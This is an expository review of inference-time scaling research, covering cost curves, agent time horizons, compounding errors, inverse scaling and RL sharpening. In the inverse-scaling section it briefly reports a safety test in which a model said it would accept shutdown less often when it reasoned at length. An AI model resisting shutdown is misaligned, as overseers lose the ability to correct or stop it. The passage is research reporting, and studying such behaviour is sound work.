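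A benchmark score can rise smoothly with the token limit even if each task goes from unsolved to solved at a particular limit, because some tasks need more tokens than others. If 10% of the tasks need between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, another 10% need between 100,000 and a million, and so on, each tenfold increase in the limit adds 10 percentage points to the score.

The results are less regular on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports the score and total cost at each effort level in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It ran Astra in two harnesses, the programs that connect the model to the games. In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

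| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: total cost | Reasoning preserved: score | Reasoning preserved: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

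With its reasoning preserved, Astra's cost fell with each increase in effort. A likely reason is that thinking harder about each move reduces the number of moves needed, and every move costs money. At maximum effort, changing the harness cut the cost by a third and raised the score by 36 points. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also used fewer output tokens.

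These curves don't represent every benchmark. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically flatten as thinking time increases. On a broader index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task. At each of Astra's effort levels, no other model in the comparison scored higher for the same cost or less.

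METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed ways to summarise such curves in a July 2026 note. Comparing scores at a fixed level of spending works if the curves are flat at that level, but otherwise the ranking can depend on the budget. Comparing the spending needed for a fixed score leaves out models that never reach it. If returns don't level off, a slope is more informative. For percentages, the slope is often the b in the formula above. For open-ended scores, such as how much faster a program runs, the relationship may be a power law, score = k·xᵉ, where x is spending. With e = 0.3, ten times the spending doubles the score.

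METR's note also compares agents with people on the same budget. For most current tasks, METR expects agents to do better with little money and people to do better with a lot. For example, if an agent with x dollars to spend scores 40 + 10·log₁₀(x) and a person with the same budget scores 10 + 25·log₁₀(x), the agent leads by 50 to 35 at $10, they tie at 60 at $100, and the person leads by 85 to 70 at $1,000. METR calls the crossing point, here $100, the expenditure horizon.

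A high score may also be poor value if a user can recognise a correct answer and retry after a wrong one. The expected cost of a correct answer is then the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If the figures in the first table applied to a single problem, $0.10 attempts that succeed 50% of the time would cost $0.20 per correct answer, and $100 attempts that succeed 80% of the time would cost $125. Retrying doesn't help with problems that short attempts never solve.

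### Ord's split between training and inference

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers at a given length, and it can also teach the model to use longer chains of reasoning. A developer pays for the training once and can spread that cost over all its users, but longer chains add to the cost of every question. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to measure the two effects separately.

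He used Epoch AI's benchmark data for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, and for the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base. Write R for the reasoning model's accuracy, B for the base model's, t for the number of tokens the base model used and T for the larger number the reasoning model used. Ord fitted a line to R at different lengths and read off R(t), the score that the reasoning model would get if it wrote as little as its predecessor. The total gain then splits into two parts:

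R(T) − B(t) = [R(t) − B(t)] + [R(T) − R(t)]

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer chains of thought used up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond. Ord concludes that most of the benefit of training reasoning models has come from using more tokens per answer.

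Two Epoch AI researchers, Anson Ho and Arden Berg, had earlier attributed about half of the gain to each source. They estimated the effect of training from Sonnet 3.7's score with its thinking mode off. In that mode, the model still wrote a visible chain of thought about twice as long as the base model's, so part of the gain they credited to training came from extra tokens. Ord's method corrects for those extra tokens.

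His data cover one pair of models from one company, and he acknowledges that a straight line fits poorly near 0% or 100%. He also tried S-shaped curves, and longer chains still accounted for most of the gain. The comparison also can't show what would happen if a developer scaled up the reinforcement learning of a model that already reasons at length.

The split also depends on the order of the two steps. Ord adds the training first, then the tokens. If he had first given the base model 30 times as many tokens, it might have gained little, because it had never learned to use them. In that case, he would have credited training with most of the 34 points on MATH. His percentages are a good guide to which gains a user has to keep paying for, but not to how much the training mattered.

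In a companion post, *How well does RL scale?*, Ord compares the two charts from o1's launch. As Epoch AI describes his argument, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half the slope of the test-time compute chart. Matching a hundredfold increase in test-time compute would therefore take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers this estimate fragile because the axes have no numbers and the charts have few points. It also cites newer training methods with more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, although at a much smaller scale. But it accepts that reinforcement learning works largely by making longer outputs useful.

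### Longer thinking or larger tasks?

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that the cost per task can rise because models take on larger tasks or because they use more compute on the same tasks, and that only the second is a bad sign. Suppose a model costs $5 to run on a job that a person would do for $100, and its successor costs $50 on a job that a person would do for $1,000. The compute has grown tenfold, but the AI still costs 5% as much as the person, and developers could repeat this kind of progress many times. If the successor instead needs $50 for the $100 job, its cost has risen to 50% of the person's, and another tenfold increase would make it more expensive than the person.

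Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with a partial exception for the results that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they aren't evidence. The argument doesn't undermine Ord's calculation. He compared two models on the same problems, so a thirtyfold increase in tokens is a rise in cost relative to a person. Redwood's objection applies to the broader claim that recent AI progress as a whole came from such increases.

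For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. It reports that token use grows with human time as a power law, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five times as many tokens at 0.7 and ten times as many at 1.0, where the number of tokens per hour of human work stays the same.

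But AISI also states that an agent uses thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. From one minute to a 40-hour week, human time grows by a factor of 2,400 and token use by a factor of about a million, which implies that token use grows as human time raised to a power of about 1.8. The two descriptions can't both be right. The first supports Redwood's view. If the second is right, agents become more expensive relative to people as tasks get longer.

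### Problem size, model size and output length

Simple tasks give a cleaner measurement, because researchers can make them longer without changing anything else. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The four tasks were adding n whole numbers, checking whether n brackets are properly nested, deciding whether a string of n digits has an odd number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list of n. They varied n from 2 to 500, with 100 problems at each size.

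Accuracy fell roughly exponentially as the problems grew:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · exp(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the starting accuracy, p∞ is the accuracy on very long problems, and ν sets how long problems can get before accuracy collapses. For addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If p₀ is 1 and p∞ is 0, the smallest model has a 2% chance of adding 100 numbers correctly and the largest has a 76% chance. Independent mistakes on 3.7% of the numbers for the smallest model and 0.27% for the largest would produce the same curves.

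On addition, ν grew with the number of parameters to the power of about 0.69. Doubling the model's size therefore extended its reach by a factor of 1.6, and extending it tenfold would take about 28 times as many parameters. The other tasks also showed diminishing returns.

The length of correct answers grew as a power of the problem size, n. On the list task the exponent was between 0.52 and 0.57, so doubling the list made the output just under 1.5 times as long. Larger models did not write consistently shorter answers. Laber and colleagues suggest that each problem needs a certain number of operations no matter what solves it, and that training rewards correct answers but not short ones.

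A larger model thus costs more per token without saving tokens, but it may still be cheaper overall. The following estimates use the simplified curves above and assume that cost per token is proportional to model size, that all attempts are equally long and that the user can recognise a correct sum. To add 50 numbers, the smallest model needs about 7 attempts and costs an eighth as much in total as the largest. To add 200 numbers, it needs nearly 2,000 attempts and costs about 24 times as much.

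The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports a similar pattern in general benchmarks, with larger models gaining more per token on harder, longer tasks and smaller models gaining more on easier ones. On average, a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much computation when answering to make up the difference.

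Laber and colleagues tested five models from one family, and DeepSeek built the largest on a different base model from the other four. The researchers measured length only for correct answers, and they counted any reasoning chain that hadn't finished after 75,000 tokens as wrong. With different training, larger models might use fewer tokens than smaller ones.

### The falling price of a given score

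Epoch AI disagrees with Ord mainly about how long the high costs will last. It estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, a capability that first costs $50,000 per use would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

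Cheaper hardware and software that produces tokens with less computation both contribute to the fall in cost, and newer models may also need fewer tokens. The time per task can fall too. In simulated timings for office tasks on a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Distillation turns part of the cost per question into a training cost. Say a developer spends $400,000 generating solutions with a large model and uses them to train a small model that saves 5 cents per question. Leaving aside the cost of the training run, the developer recovers the $400,000 after 8 million questions.

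Smaller students save more computation per token. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), R1's students have standard dense designs, which use every parameter for every token. R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the student with 32 billion parameters does almost as much computation per token as R1. The student with 1.5 billion does about 4% as much as R1, but it performed far worse on the 2024 AIME.

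Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so its estimate may overstate the fall for real work. Below some size, a model may be unable to be a capable general agent however well it is trained. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score has dropped very quickly, but that much of the progress in top scores came from models that cost more to run. On this evidence, Ord's concern and Epoch AI's reply are compatible, because someone who always wants the best available result may face rising bills even as last year's best result becomes cheap. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* adds that a shortage of computing capacity could raise the price of the newest models while other users move to smaller ones.

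### Thinking for longer than in training

All of these curves stop somewhere. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that where they stop depends on how much computation the model used per task in training. A model whose training chains had at most 100,000 tokens might gain nothing from a longer chain, or it might keep improving at a million tokens or a billion. Tillman calls the second possibility compute extrapolation.

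A single enormous training task would distort this comparison, so Tillman measures from a threshold N. Tasks that use no more than N each account for 99% of the training computation. He then describes extrapolation by two numbers:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If gains end at 20N, the ceiling is 20.
- The slope, p, compares gains beyond N with the earlier trend. If f is the curve fitted below N, the score at a larger budget x is f(N) + p·[f(x) − f(N)].

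For example, if a model scores 50% at N and the earlier trend predicts 70% at 100N, an actual score of 60% gives a slope of 0.5. A slope of 0 means the extra computation doesn't raise the score, and a slope of 1 means the trend continues unchanged.

Tillman believes that o1 and R1 stopped improving once their reasoning reached about the length used in training, and that developers began to get past this limit only in the year before he wrote, perhaps only in some fields. *e3*, a paper on teaching models to explore, independently supports the first claim. It found that most existing reasoning models did not improve beyond the token budget used in their training, but that a model could do so if it was trained to try several hypotheses, check them and refine them before answering.

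The evidence for the second claim is less direct. AISI found that the newest models scored higher with more than 100 million tokens, and it mentions one still making progress on a large programming task at up to 1 billion. But developers don't publish how much computation their models use per task in training, so outsiders can't tell whether such budgets exceed N. MIRI found that performance levels off in models from every release period, but at larger budgets in newer models. Longer training tasks could explain that shift just as well as better extrapolation.

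Where the gains end affects safety testing. If they end at N, an evaluator who tests a model up to N has seen the most it can do by that method. If they continue well past N, someone who uses 1,000 times as much computation on an open mathematical problem or a cyberattack may get results that no test revealed. AISI measures the length of cyber task that frontier models complete 80% of the time. It estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million extends this time horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

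Tillman expects better context management and larger teams of agents to raise both the ceiling and the slope. He expects higher ceilings in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can detect small steps of progress. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is more doubtful about larger teams. In the experiments he reviews, extra agents often speed up the work, but their benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may stop. He cautions that there are few experiments so far.

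## When does longer thinking fail to help, or make answers worse?

A large token budget helps only if the model stays on course long enough to use it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks from 2023 that models writing one token at a time can't do this. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and these errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

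(1 − e)ⁿ

This shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

### Errors that compound and errors that get repaired

The same formula applies to reasoning steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time.

LeCun's formula treats every error as final. Suppose instead that the model catches and repairs nine errors in ten. Lasting errors then occur in 0.1% of steps, and the chance of completing 100 steps without one rises to about 90%. At 1,000 steps the chance falls to 37%, so repair lets the model take ten times as many steps with the same chance of success, but that chance still falls as the chain gets longer.

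The decay stops if the model can still fix an error long after making it. The share of sound chains then settles at a fixed level, as it does with repeated rounds of revision. If 1% of sound chains go wrong at each step and 9% of faulty ones recover, the share settles at 90%.

Both replies assume that something reveals the error, such as a failed test or a contradiction, that the model can undo it, and that the model leaves correct steps alone. If the model in the first example also spoils one correct step in 200, its chance of completing 100 steps drops from 90% to 55%. A model that has misread the question may also check every step against the same misreading and find nothing wrong.

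DeepSeek-R1 used more than 18,000 tokens on the hardest competition problems. For a chain that long to succeed 80% of the time without any repair, no more than about one token in 80,000 could contain an error that ruins the answer. R1's chains contain visible false starts, so many of its errors are probably harmless or get fixed. LeCun's formula is therefore a poor forecast for long chains in general, though it fits some repetitive tasks. For example, Laber and colleagues' results for adding long lists of numbers match what a small, constant error rate per number would produce.

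### A half-life for AI agents

Ord applied a similar idea to agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with task length measured by how long a person would need. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. The chance of success then halves with every additional T₅₀ minutes:

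S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

T₅₀ is the agent's half-life, or METR's 50% time horizon. Setting the success rate S to 0.8 gives a task length of 0.32 × T₅₀, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, as Ord assumed, an agent's successors would need almost a year to reach 80% success on tasks of the length that the original agent completes half the time, and about three and a half years to reach 99%.

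METR's measurements show a bigger gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's results for o3 and GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Opus 4.5.

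| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | | | 3.1 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |

These figures come from METR's first task suite. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger suite, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

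A ratio above 3.1 means that agents fail at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate predicts, given how well they do on long ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that the horizon curve can't support the obvious explanation, which Ord adopted in 2026, that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. The risk might fall because an agent that has got through the early decisions has understood the job.

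But tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within each task, with a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the rest. Its 50% horizon is then 2.6 hours and its 80% horizon is 38 minutes, a ratio of 4.1. The failure rate seems to decline because the hard tasks produce most of the early failures.

### What repeated runs add

Zhao shows that running the same task twice can help to separate these explanations. With a constant failure rate λ, one run succeeds on a task of length t with probability exp(−λt). Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2λt), which is also the probability that a single run succeeds on a task twice as long. The two probabilities remain equal for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at every length. If both runs succeed more often than a single run does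 at double the length, the failure rate must rise at some point during the task.

As a rough illustration, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If it succeeds half the time on average in the mixed group, two runs will both succeed on at least 42% of tasks. On tasks twice as long, a single run would succeed only 36% of the time, based on the type of curve METR uses, drawn through GPT-5's two time horizons.

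Zhao's analysis of METR's individual runs supports the same conclusion. For the five frontier models in the older suite, comparisons of runs from separate batches ruled out a constant or falling average failure rate, given the paper's assumptions. The comparisons used separate batches because runs launched together can fail together for technical reasons. In the newer suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also offers another explanation, that human time may be only a loose measure of how hard a task is for an agent. Deciding between the two explanations would take experiments that make the same task longer.

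On either reading, failures cluster on particular tasks, which limits the value of retrying. GPT-5 would probably not solve many more than two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon, however many times it retried.

### How far METR's figures reach

METR's horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long an agent can run. METR uses times from skilled people who, like new hires, don't know the project, and most of the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

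The estimates for recent models are also very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving too few failures to show where its ability ends. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

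On 20 November, METR published new evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes an enlarged suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

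### Carrying out a plan that is already known

A model can fail a long task because it chooses a bad plan or because it makes mistakes while carrying out a good one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the second cause by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Each model received a table that matched words with numbers. At each turn, it got one or more words and had to look up their values and add them to a running total. Each lookup and addition is trivial, so any decline in accuracy over time is a failure of execution.

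If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs an error, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. That comes to 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of half a percentage point in single-step accuracy can therefore double the length of task a model can finish.

In the experiment, accuracy per step did not stay constant. Models became more likely to make a mistake when the conversation already contained their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this by planting errors in the history and found that accuracy at a later turn fell as the share of planted errors rose. They call this effect self-conditioning. It differs from the ordinary difficulty with long texts, because accuracy can differ between histories of the same length. Larger models were as prone to it as smaller ones.

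Thinking before each answer reduced the effect and let models take many more steps within one turn. Models that had to answer immediately managed only a few steps, while GPT-5 executed more than 1,000 and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, executed 432. Here, longer thinking offset some of the harm that long tasks cause, contrary to what LeCun's formula would suggest.

One reading of Zhao's results implies that the failure rate rises during a task, and self-conditioning would have that effect. But METR's tasks are far more varied than adding numbers, and the two findings may have different causes.

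### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used four puzzles to argue that reasoning models break down beyond a certain complexity. They could adjust the size of each puzzle and check every move with a program. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

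"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with models that answered without long chains, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off. On the smallest puzzles, the models without long chains did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Long reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond some size both kinds of model scored zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains, even though they had plenty of their token budget left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

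Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short comment written with Claude. The models had to list every move, and a tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With 15 disks, that is 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, but the limit was 64,000 tokens. Some models wrote that they were cutting the list short. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves, models wrote a correct one. He also pointed out that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the Apple researchers had marked models wrong for not solving it. Lawsen intended the comment partly as a joke, and it contains errors, but the objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct.

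Neither objection covers all the failures. Eight disks need only 255 moves, which fit easily within the limit. A small, steady error rate could explain much of the collapse on this puzzle, because the number of moves grows so fast. The following chances assume 99.9% accuracy per move and no repairs:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
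| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This looks like a sudden collapse on a chart plotted by number of disks, although nothing changes from one move to the next. The river-crossing results need another explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk tower but failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes only 11 moves. The Apple researchers suggested that the model had seen few examples of larger crossings in training.

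In a later paper, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that output length was not an obstacle. The models still had trouble at around eight disks. But when the researchers used only river-crossing puzzles that have a solution, models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without long reasoning. Each prompt contained only the current arrangement and the strategy, and the model returned one move. The program kept sampling until one answer led the others by a fixed number of votes. Voting corrected errors before they could affect later moves, and no prompt included earlier mistakes.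 People supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so the result shows that compounding errors are avoidable in a task whose structure is known in advance, but not that a model could find such a structure itself.

With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra earned near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 games that differ from Apple's puzzles but also require long sequences of moves.

### When more reasoning lowers the score

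In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which a model does worse because it reasons for longer. Standard arithmetic benchmarks showed no such decline, and neither did most of an older collection of tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. The researchers therefore wrote five new tasks and added 15 existing tests of safety-related behaviour.

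Researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They either told the model how much to think, or sampled several answers to each question without that instruction and ranked them by length. The first method is closer to a causal test, because the second leaves it unclear whether a long chain of reasoning caused the error or the model wrote more because it was already struggling with the question. They counted a change in accuracy as a trend only if it exceeded 2 percentage points and the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

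Two of the tasks hide a trivial question among distracting details. In one example, someone has an apple and an orange, there is a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious, and the model must count the fruits. As Claude models reasoned longer, they increasingly tried to use the probability. OpenAI's o-series models resisted such distractions better, but when a question resembled a famous puzzle, they tended to apply that puzzle's solution.

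In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. With little reasoning, they relied sensibly on hours of study, but with more, some shifted to weaker clues such as sleep and stress, and their predictions got worse. Giving them worked examples largely corrected this. Longer reasoning also made answers worse on logic puzzles about matching people with their houses and belongings, as models kept testing possibilities and doubting deductions they had already made.

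One of the safety tests measured how often the model said it would accept being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 said so in 60% of its answers without extended reasoning and 47% with it. These answers may differ from what the model would actually do.

In most of these cases, the first idea was right and further reasoning gave the model more chances to abandon it. Gema and colleagues built the tasks to bring out this failure, so the results don't measure how common it is in ordinary use. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

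Training can remove at least some of the effect. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports on models that answer questions about sound recordings. An untrained model's accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning got longer, and ordinary reinforcement learning produced erratic scores with no clear benefit from length. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, which the model reached with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, or a couple of sentences.

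### Work without a reliable check

Longer reasoning helps most when the model can recognise progress. Suppose a model writes 16 drafts of an essay, and their quality follows a bell curve. A perfect judge would pick a draft that is on average 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical one. If the judge's scores have only a 0.2 correlation with true quality, the gain shrinks to 0.35 standard deviations. Even with 1,000 drafts, that judge would gain only 0.65, less than a perfect judge gains from three drafts. A model faces the same difficulty when it has to decide within its own chain of thought whether to keep or drop an approach.

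The METR evaluations of November 2026 tested judgment of this kind. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is also harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, so models get less practice at such work. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues had noticed that agents struggled in settings that gave no clear feedback or required them to seek out information.

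Records of real work show lower success than the benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart suggest lengths 41 times greater for Google and 33 times greater for OpenAI. Part of this gap comes from METR's use of people new to a project, who can take up to ten times as long as an expert. Naam also compares the company data with an extrapolation from a general capability index, which could be wrong. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for employees.

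OpenAI's *Research acceleration* suggests that missing checks don't explain all of these failures. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant over time, doubling the task length should have cut the success rate from 46% to about 21%. The kind of work made a bigger difference than the length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models, even though developers can test such code by running it.

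## Does training for long reasoning add new ability or sharpen what was there?

More reinforcement learning might help agents with the research tasks they now fail, either by teaching a model to solve problems that its base model could never solve or by making it more reliable on problems that the base model sometimes solved. Researchers call the second effect sharpening. If RLVR only sharpens, then the base model, which learned mostly from human text, limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

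A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so with enough attempts any base model would write any proof by chance. Researchers therefore fix a number of attempts, often 128 or 256, and count a problem as within a model's reach if at least one attempt succeeds. By this standard, a problem that the base model solves once in 100,000 attempts would almost certainly count as out of reach. If training raised that rate to one in two, some people would call the result a new ability and others an extreme case of sharpening.

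### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested open models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after RLVR. Most of the models tested on mathematics were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. Each model got the same prompts before and after RLVR, without worked examples, and could use up to 16,384 tokens per attempt.

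The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% on the Minerva mathematics benchmark at 128 attempts.

A crossover like this can occur when training helps on easy problems and hurts on hard ones. Suppose a test has one of each:

| | Success rate, easy problem | Success rate, hard problem | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 128 attempts |
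|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 2% | 21% | 96% |
| Trained model | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 56% |

Here the base model overtakes the trained model at five attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-7B on Minerva. After training, the model solved more problems nearly every time, but there were also more problems that it never solved. In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. On the 2024 AIME, a base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its trained version solved.

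Training makes a model's answers less varied, which partly explains why it does worse than the base model when both get many attempts. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its results over many attempts improved slightly but still fell short of the base model's.

They also checked whether the base model could have written the trained model's chains. Their measure was perplexity, which for a response of T tokens is

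exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token | everything before it))

A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model's prediction of each token was as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. For two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most predictable responses. This is weak evidence, because perplexity averages over all the tokens. If a 1,000-token chain contains one decisive step that the base model would take once in a thousand tries, that step raises the perplexity by only 0.7%.

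Distillation had a different effect from RLVR. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains still scored well above its base model as the number of attempts grew. R1's chains could contain methods that the Qwen model might never have produced in its own attempts.

### Strong reasoning without training

If the ability is already in the base model, a better way of sampling might bring it out. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du tried this with no training and no outside signal about which answers were right. Their program favours complete chains that the base model already considers probable. It aims to draw each chain z for question x with probability

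p(z | x)^α / Σ p(z′ | x)^α

where α is greater than 1 and the sum runs over all possible chains z′. This is called the power distribution, and it differs from sampling each token at a low temperature. Suppose the first token is either A, with probability 0.4, or B, with probability 0.6. A leads to a single continuation, while B leads to six equally likely ones, so the chain through A has a probability of 0.4 and each chain through B has 0.1. At α = 4, the power distribution picks the chain through A 98% of the time. A temperature of 1/4 applied token by token picks A only 16% of the time, because it ignores what comes after B.

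Nobody can compute the sum over all chains, so Karan and Du used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique for sampling from such distributions. In a simple version, the program takes a finished chain and has the base model rewrite it from a random point. It always accepts a more probable rewrite. It accepts one that is half as probable with probability (1/2)^(α−1), which is one in eight at α = 4. After many rounds, the distribution of the chains approaches the power distribution.

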